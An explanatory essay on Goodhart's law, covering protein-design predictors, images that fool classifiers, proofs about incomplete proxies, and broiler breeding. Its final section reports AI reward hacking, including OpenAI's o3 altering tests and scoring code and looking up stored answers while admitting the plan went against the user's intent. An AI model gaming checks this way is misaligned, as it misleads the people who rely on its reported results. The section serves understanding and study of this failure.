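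In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* (2023), Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues trained 100 neural networks on the same measurements of mutated GB1, a small piece of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. They varied only the random numbers each network started from. The networks' predictions agreed for variants with one or two mutations, the range covered by the training data. Beyond that range, the predictions diverged more with each added mutation, and some were too extreme to be believable. Since the predictions conflicted, many of the networks must have been badly wrong about distant variants.

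A search for high scores favors inputs where such errors raise the score. If people met the errors only by chance, they might do little harm, since random errors tend to cancel. Suppose a designer can combine any of 1,000 possible changes to an object. The effects of the changes add up and are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The designer's estimates of these effects have errors with a standard deviation of 0.75. For ten changes picked at random, the predicted total will typically be off by about 2.4, in either direction. For the ten changes with the highest estimates, the predicted total is about 33 and the true total is about 21, so the score is too high by about 12.

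This is still regressional Goodhart, and the designer has done very well, since ten random changes would rarely add more than 6. The more serious failure, extremal Goodhart, occurs if the effects stop adding up, for example because ten changes that each help on their own ruin the object together. Learned scores are especially prone to this because their behaviour far from the data depends largely on accidents of training.

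The space outside the data is also enormous. GB1 has about 540,000 variants with one or two mutations, and researchers have measured nearly all of them. It has around 10²³ variants with ten mutations. If a network badly overrated only one in a billion of those, a search would still have about 10¹⁴ overrated variants to move towards.

### Photographs and synthesized pictures

The picture in a photo collection that a classifier most confidently labels a starfish will usually show a starfish. Constructing a picture to maximize the same score often gives a very different result, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) reported in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. An evolutionary algorithm kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class. It repeatedly made random changes to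 one of these images, and the altered image replaced the current best in any class where it scored higher.

In one version, the algorithm evolved small networks that draw regular patterns. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in these patterns was 88%, about the same as for natural photographs, and it was at least 99.99% for many of them. People could not recognize the labelled objects in the patterns. Changing pixels one by one worked less well, with a median confidence of 22% after 20,000 generations, but for 45 classes it still produced images that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence. Gradient ascent, which follows the slope of the score directly, also reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognizable images.

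Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognizable pictures, and their drawing method could make them. People had used the same method to breed recognizable objects on Picbreeder, a website where visitors choose which images become the parents of the next generation. AlexNet's first guess about those objects often fitted the name the breeder had given them. So the search space contained pictures that both people and AlexNet recognized, but AlexNet's score did not favour them over pictures that people could not recognize.

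The score favoured features that distinguish one class from the rest. The evolved starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the baseball image had red stitching on a white background. In photographs, such features appear with the whole object, so they're good evidence of it. A search can produce them without the object and then repeat them. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements, AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly.

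Their main explanation was that a classifier learns the boundaries between classes without learning where the photographs of each class end. With two classes, a standard classifier computes

confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where s is the evidence for one class over the other. Suppose ordinary photographs have values of s between 2 and 5, which correspond to confidences of 88% and 99.3%. A search that reaches s = 10 gets a confidence of 99.995%, although no photograph has ever been there. The formula treats distance from the boundary as certainty, even when it's also distance from all the training data. A model that also estimated how probable each image was could discount its own confidence in strange ones, but in 2014 no such model worked well at this scale.

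*Feature Visualization* (2017) compares dataset pictures and synthesized pictures for single units inside another classifier, GoogLeNet. Dataset pictures can mislead because the feature that activates a unit usually appears alongside other things. Synthesis can isolate the feature, but a single synthesized picture may show only part of what a unit responds to. One unit's synthesized picture looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The researchers then synthesized several pictures at once, adding a reward for differences between them. These pictures suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. The dataset pictures supported that, since one of them showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

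Without constraints, though, synthesis gave mostly noise and fine repetitive patterns. *Feature Visualization* places the remedies on a spectrum between unconstrained search and picking from the dataset. A mild remedy is to penalize fine-grained noise, or to require that a picture keep its score when slightly shifted or rotated. A stronger one is to search only among the outputs of a generator trained on real pictures. Stronger constraints make the results more realistic but make it harder to tell what came from the classifier and what came from the constraint. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), naive optimization still often produces the same kind of noise.

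Optimizing the same score can produce noise or a decent picture, depending on how the search builds the image. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a caption. Adjusting the pixels directly produced noise that CLIP rated highly. They then built each picture as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and adjusted all the layers together while randomly shifting the picture and adding noise to it. After 100 steps, this produced recognizable volcanoes and winter streets, with no training in how to generate images. The layers didn't stop the search from spelling out the subject in letters, so they also had to penalize resemblance to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

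### Have newer classifiers closed the gap?

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the 2014 experiments on AlexNet and on two later designs, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a very simple hill-climber. It starts with a black image, sets one colour value of a random pixel to a random level, and keeps the change if the classifier's confidence in the target class rises. These were the median confidences over the 1,000 classes, in percent:

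| Classifier | Evolving all pixels, 8,000 queries per class | Hill-climber, 50,000 queries | Hill-climber after retraining, 150,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9 | 96.9 | 97.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 98.0 | 99.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1 | 99.6 | nearly 100 |

The newest of these classifiers was the easiest to fool. The hill-climber typically left more than 96% of the image untouched, so the resulting images were almost entirely black with scattered coloured dots. It failed to fool AlexNet for about one class in nine.

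Gupta and colleagues retrained their classifiers with thousands of fooling images as an extra class, as Nguyen and colleagues had done in 2014. In the 2014 study, this lowered the ImageNet classifier's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. But on a smaller classifier of handwritten digits, evolution still reached 99.99% after 15 rounds of retraining. The ImageNet improvement was also partly superficial, because the retrained classifier had learned to detect how the images were drawn. It put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images, drawn by the same method, in the fooling class. Gupta and colleagues retrained only each classifier's final layer, so deeper retraining might help more. In both studies, the new examples covered only the errors that earlier searches had found.

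Adversarial training is more thorough. While the classifier is learning, an attacker algorithm makes small changes to each training photograph to cause mistakes, and the classifier trains on the altered versions. The resulting models are called robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 30 robust ImageNet classifiers published up to 2024. They averaged 73.1% accuracy on ordinary photographs, about 8.5 points below ordinary classifiers with the same architectures. Even after this training, their accuracy fell to an average of 46.7% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, which keeps the image very close to the original photograph.

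Robust training changes what such a search finds. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) optimized small changes to images using models that predict brain activity. Standard models produced uninterpretable noise, while robust models produced meaningful changes that had similar effects on other models. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) reports that under robust classifiers, adversarial images are almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones in energy, a measure of how improbable an image is under the model.

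Robust training offers no such guarantee for images further from real photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images on which two of four strong robust classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one favouring "lion" and the other "race car". The search could use only the outputs of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, so every image contained something resembling an object. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for the resulting 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image.

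Each classifier agreed with people's choices about half the time on images aimed at it, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. The four classifiers had to average about 50% because, when two classifiers give opposite answers, a person must agree with exactly one of them. But one classifier could have scored much higher if others had scored lower. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier whose probabilities matched human judgments would have agreed with people about 86% to 88% of the time, far more often than any of the four did.

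Agreement was higher, at 64.6% to 72.0%, when a classifier judged images that the search had aimed at other models. For 17 robust classifiers not used to make the images, agreement with individual people averaged 67.3%, compared with 81.3% between two people. The experiment's design doesn't guarantee these lower figures, so they are stronger evidence that robust classifiers still judge unusual pictures differently from people. Among the 17, those that held up better under attack did not agree more with people. Using a generator to keep images looking natural therefore narrows the search but does not remove the score's errors.

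### Proteins designed by a learned predictor

A laboratory can measure the true value of whatever protein a search proposes. Fahlberg and colleagues designed new variants of the protein GB1 using eight predictors, all trained on variants with one or two mutations. The simplest was a linear model, which adds up the separate effects of each mutation. A fully connected network could also represent interactions between mutations. Three convolutional networks detected patterns along the protein's sequence, and a graph network used its three-dimensional structure. The other two predictors were ensembles of 100 convolutional networks each.

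For each predictor, the researchers used simulated annealing to search for variants with the highest predicted binding at exactly 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations. They selected 41 varied designs for each combination of predictor and mutation count, or 1,968 in all. They then displayed the designs on the surfaces of yeast cells and measured how well each one bound to antibodies.

Nearly all the designs with 5 or 10 mutations from the linear model and the fully connected network bound more strongly than natural GB1, even though no variant in the training data had more than two mutations. Past 10 mutations, most designs from every predictor were inactive. When the researchers retested five of the best designs with 20 mutations, all bound less well than natural GB1, although the search had also chosen these for high predicted binding.

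Many of the convolutional and graph networks' designs with 40 or 50 mutations reached the yeast's surface, which usually requires a stable folded protein, but didn't bind to antibodies. Of ten retested individually, nine appeared on the surface at least as abundantly as natural GB1. Fahlberg and colleagues suggest that these networks had mostly learned about folding. A mutation can stop GB1 binding by damaging the part that touches the antibody, but far more often it makes the protein unfold. A network that predicts folding will therefore predict binding well among variants with one or two mutations. But a protein with 40 mutations chosen to score well on the network can keep its fold and lose the binding site. If this explanation is right, the failure is a clear case of extremal Goodhart.

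The experiment also had each predictor rank 121,174 variants with four mutations that other researchers had already measured. The graph network was the best at identifying the true top 100, however many variants it could select. Yet its own designs with only five or ten mutations were clearly worse than those of the linear model, which had predicted the existing variants less accurately. The comparison is imperfect because the ranked variants differed at only four positions in the protein, whereas the designs could change any part of it. Still, a developer who chose a predictor by its results on existing variants would have made a poor choice for design.

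### Why some searches beyond the data succeed

A search can go far beyond its data if the rule it has learned still holds there. The linear model did well near GB1 because most effects of a few mutations add up. Green fluorescent proteins, which glow under blue or ultraviolet light, are another example. In *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design*, Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues (2022) considered designs up to 48 mutations away from natural ones. One of their proteins has about 10¹¹⁰ variants at that distance, of which perhaps as few as one in 10¹¹ work. Adding up the separate effects of mutations explained 59% to 82% of the variation in brightness in the proteins they studied, and neural networks then accounted for interactions between mutations.

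The commentary *Lighting up protein design* calls the work a successful case study, although some variants expected to glow did not. It concludes that a network needs data only on single mutations and on interactions within small groups. *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network*, a study of RNA molecules that act as enzymes, similarly found that training mostly on lightly mutated variants was enough to predict distant ones, because simple interactions largely determined which variants worked. These findings may not hold for a protein in which large groups of mutations interact strongly.

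Researchers can also build the mechanism into the model. *D-LIM* (2026) describes a network in which mutations affect an organism's fitness through a few biochemical quantities, such as enzyme activity. To predict the fitness of a mutant outside the training range, researchers measure those quantities directly and use the model to combine them. The extrapolation relies on a smooth, partly known relationship between enzyme activity and fitness instead of the output of an unconstrained network.

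When nobody knows the mechanism, disagreement between networks can be a sign that a score is unreliable. One of Fahlberg and colleagues' ensembles scored each variant by the fifth percentile of its 100 networks' predictions, so a variant got a high score only if about 95 of them predicted at least that score. The search could therefore no longer favor a variant because of one network's error. This ensemble matched the simple models at 5 and 10 mutations, whereas single convolutional networks did much worse. It also produced the most distant variant that still bound to antibodies, which had 20 mutations and bound only weakly.

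Ensembles don't help with errors that their members share. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidences of three differently built image classifiers, and an evolutionary search still found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An average that high requires at least 70% from each classifier.

New measurements can also reveal shared errors. *Engineering Dehalogenase Enzymes Using Variational Autoencoder-Generated Latent Spaces and Microfluidics* (2025) describes three rounds of designing an enzyme, with laboratory tests after each. The share of designs that dissolved, as a working enzyme must, rose from 11% in the first round to 66% in the second and 75% in the third. The best design stayed stable at temperatures up to 9 °C higher, and activity increased by as much as 3.5 times. The tests also led the researchers to restrict their search, and they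 recommend designs that closely resemble natural proteins and have few inserted or deleted pieces. A search can be restricted in a similar way by penalizing candidates that are far from its data.

New measurements don't always work as extra training data. *Using experimental results of protein design to guide biomolecular energy-function development* (2026) describes an attempt to improve Rosetta, a program that scores protein designs by estimating their energy. Fitting the score directly to laboratory results for failed designs did not generalize well to new data. The researchers therefore used the failures to identify a recurring fault, in which designs packed atoms too closely. They found the same fault in accurately measured natural structures and used those to correct the score.

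The July 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* still described current models as far more reliable for known kinds of sequence than for designs beyond them. The results from *BoltzGen* (2025), a model that generates proteins to bind a chosen target, look more encouraging. Its developers chose nine targets unlike any protein whose structure had been recorded while bound to another molecule. They tested at most 15 designs per target and found a strong binder for six of the nine. The targets were new, but the designs could still follow general patterns of how proteins fit together, which the model may have learned from other examples. The success rate also counts a target as solved if a single design works, even if other designs that the model scored highly fail. If every design had the same independent chance of binding, a chance of about 7% would be enough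 to solve two thirds of the targets in 15 attempts each.

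## What happens to the things the score leaves out?

A score can be accurate about everything it measures and still leave out things people care about. What happens to those things depends on how they are connected to what the score measures.

Suppose someone picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, and the score leaves out a quality that varies independently of it. The winner's expected level of that quality is just the population average, and it would be the same with a million candidates. For example, an employer who hires the fastest typist can expect an average singing voice, however many people apply.

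The result can be very different when the scored and omitted qualities draw on the same limited resource. Suppose schools divide their budgets between exam preparation, which alone determines their score, and everything else, such as music and sport. Budgets are normally distributed, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Each school splits its budget evenly, then moves a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5, from one kind of spending to the other. Each kind of spending then has a variance of 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, and their covariance is 2.25 − 0.25 = 2, so their correlation is 0.8. The school with the highest score out of 1,000 will spend about 10.1 on exams and 9.1 on everything else, because its total budget is large.

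Now suppose an average school, with a budget of 10, keeps adjusting its spending to raise its score. It ends up spending all 10 on exams and nothing on music or sport. Its score almost matches that of the best of the 1,000 schools. The correlation of 0.8 did not predict this because it came from differences between budgets, and this school could only change how it divided its budget.

### A model with one shared budget

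Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this problem in general in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and true value increases with each one. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising any attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. An optimizer changes the world in small steps to make the proxy as high as possible.

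Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose the process has settled while some omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the resource to increase a scored attribute. The new state would be possible and would have a higher proxy score, so the process had not settled. This argument doesn't depend on correlations, and it applies even if people care far more about the omitted attribute than about the scored one.

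In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content recommendation service care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the service starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, and that the floor is zero. If the two scored attributes rise together and the two omitted ones fall together, this is what happens:

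| Each scored attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is very good. Because the budget limits squares, giving up a little diversity at a level of 7 frees enough budget to raise revenue by about seven times as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the trade is one for one, and true value peaks. By (7, 7, 1, 1) the service gives up seven units of what the score omits for each unit it gains. The last 1% increase in the proxy lowers true value by almost 2 units, about half as much as the earlier fall from 20 to 16.

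### When is a loss guaranteed?

Optimizing the score can raise the true value even when everything the score omits is lost. A service that started at (0, 0, 10, 0), with its whole budget spent on diversity, would go from a true value of 10 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem therefore gives conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy is certain to do harm.

For any chosen level of true value, however low, a state counts as acceptable if it is possible and at least that good. The theorem requires the set of acceptable states to be compact, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or unacceptable state. It also requires some omitted attribute to have a low enough floor. If both conditions hold, optimizing any proxy that leaves out at least one attribute eventually pushes true value down to the chosen level or below it.

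The proof resembles the first one. Because the acceptable states form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. Starting from that state, slightly lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise a scored one gives a higher proxy score than any acceptable state has. An optimizer that keeps raising the proxy must therefore leave the acceptable set.

To see how much the floor matters, suppose that well-being can fall below zero, meaning that the service actively harms its community, and that each unit below zero frees one more unit of the budget. Diversity still can't fall below zero. (The original rule doesn't work here, because the square of a negative number is positive, so harm would use up the budget.)

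| Floor for well-being | Final proxy | Final true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| −10 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| −50 | 17.3 | −32.7 |
| −100 | 20.0 | −80.0 |

Someone who saw only the proxy would think that the service in the last row was doing best.

The compactness condition fails if trading one attribute for another never becomes less favorable. Suppose true value is the sum of two attributes, and that sum can be at most 10. Lowering one attribute by 1,000 then lets the other rise by 1,000, and true value stays at 10 however many times this is repeated. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resource spent on it. Their simplest guarantee of compactness requires, among other things, that sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, either because people care less about having more of it or because more of it becomes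 harder to produce. Both are common, but they have to be checked case by case.

In a published review for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one referee of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) paraphrased its second theorem as saying that moving arbitrarily far must ruin things unless one can move arbitrarily far without ruining them. The complaint is fair, because the theorem's conditions nearly contain its conclusion. The important question about any real system is therefore whether it meets those conditions.

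### When omitted qualities survive

The first theorem depends on being able to raise the score by giving up some of what the score leaves out, which isn't always possible. If an omitted quality doesn't compete for the resource, lowering it frees none of that resource. Optimization then puts no pressure on the quality, although it may still change by accident.

Some omitted qualities also help to produce the scored ones. Suppose a service divides 10 units of effort between selling advertisements and looking after its community. Its revenue is the square root of the product of the two amounts, because advertisements earn nothing once the users have left. Revenue is highest when the service spends 5 units on each. If true value is revenue plus the effort spent on the community, this split gives a true value of 10. The maximum is about 12.1, with about 8.5 units spent on the community. Optimizing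 for revenue therefore protects the community, but only to the extent that doing so increases revenue.

A high floor also limits the damage. If a law kept diversity and well-being at 3 or more in the original example, the service would end with a true value of 18.8, up from 16.

The referees doubted that the model described real systems. One thought that the results depended heavily on assuming that more of everything is always better, and that the setting was too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem. Another objected that the model assumed an agent able to do almost anything, while engineers built and tested AI systems for narrow tasks. That objection is weaker than it was in 2020 because developers now sell general-purpose agents, but the same referee also doubted that a fixed list of numbers can represent human preferences, and that doubt still stands.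 NeurIPS's meta-review (2020) also listed applicability as a concern, but recommended the paper for turning accepted lore into mathematics.

### Holding things constant, or changing the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the optimizer from changing any omitted attribute. If the proxy values the scored attributes correctly and the others stay fixed, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. But this may leave little room for improvement. At (1, 1, 7, 7) the service has already used its whole budget, so with diversity and well-being fixed at 7 it can't improve at all, even though a true value of 20 is possible.

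A referee raised the further problem that the world changes by itself. If a garden contains a growing tree and the score leaves out its height, an agent that must hold the height constant will have to keep cutting the tree back.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each step, people score the attributes with the highest sensitivity, then replace the proxy or switch the optimizer off before other attributes become more valuable to raise. In the example, they would score revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, then stop. This works only if the optimizer moves slowly compared with the people watching it and doesn't waste resources. If it could destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

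Combining the remedies works better still. The proxy counts only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the optimizer must leave the rest unchanged. From (1, 1, 7, 7), it might first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, then well-being for engagement until both are 5. True value rises from 16 to 18 and then to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method reaches the best possible state in general, provided that true value has no increasing returns and the constraint is similarly well behaved.

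The sensitivities are hard to know. The tree referee argued that anyone who could calculate them would already know the true value and could use that as the score. This is mostly right, but people can sometimes notice that something has become scarce even if they couldn't have listed it beforehand, and animal breeders have had to work this way.

### Chickens bred for growth

Commercial breeding of meat chickens, or broilers, is a guided search that has run since the mid-twentieth century. According to *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding* (Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues, 2023), breeders at first scored birds by their weight early in life and made the best males and females the parents of the next generation.

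Researchers at the University of Alberta measured the effect by raising three strains of chicken on the same modern feed. Two came from flocks that had not been selectively bred since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial broiler from 2005. At 56 days, their average weights were 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams. The standard deviation in the 1957 strain was about 18% of its average weight, so the 2005 average was about 20 standard deviations above the 1957 average. The heaviest of a million 1957 birds would probably have weighed about 1.7 kilograms. As with the Illinois maize lines, repeated selective breeding produced a far more extreme result than picking from the original population could have.

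The birds' proportions changed as well. Breast muscle made up about 9% of body mass at five weeks in a strain unselected since the 1950s, and nearly 18% in a modern one, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. This looks like what happens in the model, where resources shift towards what the score rewards.

The clearest harm was to the birds' legs. In a study by Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, trained assessors watched about 51,000 birds walk, in 176 British flocks shortly before slaughter. They found that 27.6% walked poorly, at a level where other research suggests that birds can be in pain, and 3.3% could hardly walk. Farmers had already culled some of the lame birds. The main risk factors were linked to fast growth.

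Fast growth itself contributes to lameness, whatever a bird's weight or genes. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* describes an experiment with 13 kinds of chicken in which birds that reached 2.7 kilograms in 54 days walked worse, by a full point on a three-point scale, than birds that took 81 days to reach the same weight. In another experiment, researchers slowed the growth of birds of one modern breed by feeding them less, and the slower-growing birds had better gaits and stronger bones.

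Fast growth can also overload the heart. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* attributes ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, to muscles that have outgrown the heart and lungs supplying them with oxygen. It cites a comparison of two strains in which the faster-growing one had more deaths from ascites. In *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, Kościów, Lisiecka and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska (2026) report that the heart's main pumping chamber narrowed with each beat by 22% in broilers with ascites, 39% in healthy broilers and 43% in Leghorns, a breed kept for eggs. They warn against concluding that rapid growth makes heart failure inevitable, and the small gap between healthy broilers and Leghorns supports them. In the Alberta experiment, too, the 2005 birds' hearts weighed about as much as expected for the 1957 strain at the same body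 weight.

Growth is also negatively correlated with reproduction in broiler breeding stock, according to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*. The parents of broilers carry the same genes for growth and appetite, so farmers have to restrict their feed to keep them fit to breed. Neeteson and colleagues acknowledge that restricting feed raises welfare concerns of its own. Selecting for a scored trait can therefore harm animals other than the ones breeders measure.

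Dairy cattle have a similar history, although breeding is slower because a cow usually has only one calf a year. The average American cow's annual milk yield more than doubled between 1960 and 2000, partly through breeding and partly through better feed and care. Over the same period, Holsteins, the main dairy breed, became harder to get pregnant.

These records only partly support the model. The omitted traits got worse, but none fell to its floor. A chicken that can't walk can't reach its feed, and a cow that never has a calf gives no milk, so selection for production protects legs and fertility to some extent. Lameness also has a mechanical cause, besides any diversion of resources. Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska (2026), in *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens*, explain that a larger breast moves the bird's weight forward and puts more load on its joints. Management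 also makes a big difference. In Knowles and colleagues' survey, one company had poor walking in 8.5% of its birds at the first visit, while the other four had rates of 23% to 30%.

### What happened when breeders added the missing traits

Breeders rank animals by an index, a weighted sum of traits, so they can respond to a side effect by adding it to the index. *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines* (Kapell, Hill and colleagues, 2012) follows three lines owned by the breeding company Aviagen, which began selecting harder for sound legs after 1984. Staff excluded every bird with a visible leg deformity from breeding. They also avoided breeding from healthy birds in families prone to leg problems, and checked for hidden defects with a portable X-ray device.

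All the leg disorders that Kapell and colleagues tracked became less common in all three lines, while the birds' weight at selection rose by 34 to 39 grams a year. A 1984 study had predicted that programmes selecting for weight could at best stop leg disorders from becoming more common.

The conflict between growth and legs turned out to be fairly weak. A genetic correlation measures how far the genes that raise one trait also raise another. Between body weight and the various leg disorders, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.37, so many birds had genes that were good for both. Under the normal model, suppose growth and leg soundness have a correlation of −0.3 and breeders can measure both equally well. For each standard deviation of selection, different indexes give these changes:

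| Index | Change in growth | Change in leg soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth only | 1.00 | −0.30 |
| Growth + 0.3 × soundness | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Growth + soundness | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Leg health steadily worsens when the index leaves it out, but preventing this would reduce progress in growth by only about 5%. Real breeders would have to give up somewhat more growth, because leg disorders are only weakly heritable and so harder to select against. Still, an omitted trait can get much worse even when protecting it would barely slow progress on the others.

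Most of Kapell's co-authors worked for Aviagen, and the figures don't correct for changes in feed, lighting or the age at which staff examined the birds. But Canadian slaughterhouse inspectors also recorded a decline, rejecting 4.8 of every 10,000 birds for twisted legs in 1999 and 0.2 in 2007.

Knowles and colleagues found a lot of lameness in Britain after two decades of this selection, but they measured something different from Kapell and colleagues. Kapell and colleagues counted specific defects in five-week-old purebred birds on well-kept farms, whereas Knowles and colleagues scored how well older, crossbred birds walked on commercial farms. Improvements also take about four years to pass from the breeding lines to ordinary farms. Aviagen has since added a walking test to its leg examination, and Neeteson and colleagues, who work for the company, report that the gait of its main broiler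 improved steadily from 2016 to 2022.

Breeders have also added other traits to the index. Neeteson and colleagues report that the typical breeding goal covered one or a few traits in the 1950s and now covers 30 to 40. Since 1991, Aviagen has measured the oxygen in its birds' blood to find those at risk of ascites. Canadian records show a large fall in that condition, which Neeteson and colleagues credit to both breeding and better management. In dairy cattle, the United States added the fertility of a bull's daughters to its main national index in 2003, and the long genetic decline in fertility later stopped and began to reverse.

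Breeders have had to keep adding traits to the list because new side effects keep appearing. One is wooden breast, in which the breast muscle hardens. Kościów and colleagues describe a comparison of 14 strains in which the conventional fast-growing ones generally had the most wooden breast at heavier weights. Selection seems able to help here too. In another study they cite, a population with about two more years of breeding had 18% less wooden breast and a slightly higher breast yield.

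Lisiecka and colleagues conclude that leg problems have not disappeared, and that nobody yet knows whether better breeding can fully make up for continued selection for fast growth and large breasts. Slower growth would help, but *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a bird bred to reach slaughter weight in 56 days, about 23 days later than today's birds, would need 27% more feed energy. Pushing growth to its apparent biological limit would save only 8%.

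## What changes when the system being scored can learn how it is scored?

In adversarial Goodhart, candidates respond to how they are scored. Job applicants who know how an employer ranks them can prepare for the ranking, and an AI system may find ways to score well without doing the work. By contrast, scouts' interest in height didn't make the men in Lewis's basketball example tall, and an upcoming chemical analysis doesn't make an ear of maize oilier.

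In one version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect, some cause of the measurement stays constant until a reward depends on the measurement. In the cobra story, that cause is cobra breeding, which nobody did before the bounty.

Suppose score = quality + gaming, where gaming is whatever raises the score without raising quality. At first nobody games, so the correlation between score and quality is 1. Then candidates start gaming to different degrees, independently of their quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and gaming has a standard deviation of 3, the score's variance is 1 + 9 = 10, and the correlation falls to 1/√10, or 0.32. In the normal model, the average quality of the top scorer among 1,000 candidates falls from 3.2 to 1.0, which is about what picking the best of four candidates would have achieved before the gaming began.

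Gaming harms selection here because candidates game by different amounts. If every candidate gained three points by gaming, the scores would be too high but the ranking would still be perfect. The harm is greater when gaming replaces honest work. If quality and gaming have a correlation of ρ, the covariance of score and quality is 1 + 3ρ. When ρ is below −1/3, the top scorer is on average worse than a random candidate.

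An agent can also exploit noise that the score already contains. Manheim and Garrabrant call this Campbell's law, after the warning that people will try to corrupt any indicator used for decisions. Suppose a shop stocks the products with the highest ratings, and each rating is the sum of quality and packaging appeal. Quality, packaging appeal and the seller's profit margin are independent standard normal variables. The seller withdraws every product whose packaging appeal and margin fall on opposite sides of the average. Among 1,000 remaining products, the top-rated one has an average quality of 2.3, the same as without the withdrawals, but its margin is now 0.8 standard deviations above the mean instead of average. The shop could compare its ratings with quality and find nothing wrong. The shop loses out only if the seller's goal conflicts with its own, which *Goodhart Taxonomy* assumes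 because the two goals compete for the same resources.

### Reinforcement without intent

AI developers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score by cheating or exploiting a loophole. Training can produce reward hacking even if nothing in the system represents the scorer or what the designers wanted.

Suppose a model tries an exploit in 1% of its attempts at a task, and the exploit always earns full marks. Its honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. If each round of training makes the model imitate its successful attempts, the odds of exploiting rather than working honestly rise fivefold each time. The exploit's share of attempts rises from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56% and 86% over four rounds. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, it would take about 44 rounds for the exploit to reach half of all attempts.

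*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, cites an older example of an AI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Instead of finishing the race, the AI circled to hit the same targets over and over. METR points out that it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was cheating. Such a system has no aim of its own, so it fits causal or extremal Goodhart better than adversarial Goodhart.

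The toy model also suggests that reinforcement favours exploits most on hard tasks, where honest work is seldom rewarded. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 advanced models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that the later stages of training suppress cheating only while an honest solution remains achievable. That fits the toy model, though the study tested finished models and didn't track how training shaped them.

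### Reasoning about the grader

A model that can read the scoring code, or work out what the scorer checks, can find an exploit that never came up in its training. METR saw this in OpenAI's o3, which sometimes altered the tests or the scoring code and sometimes looked for a stored copy of the answer. After o3 made one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said its actions were what the user wanted.

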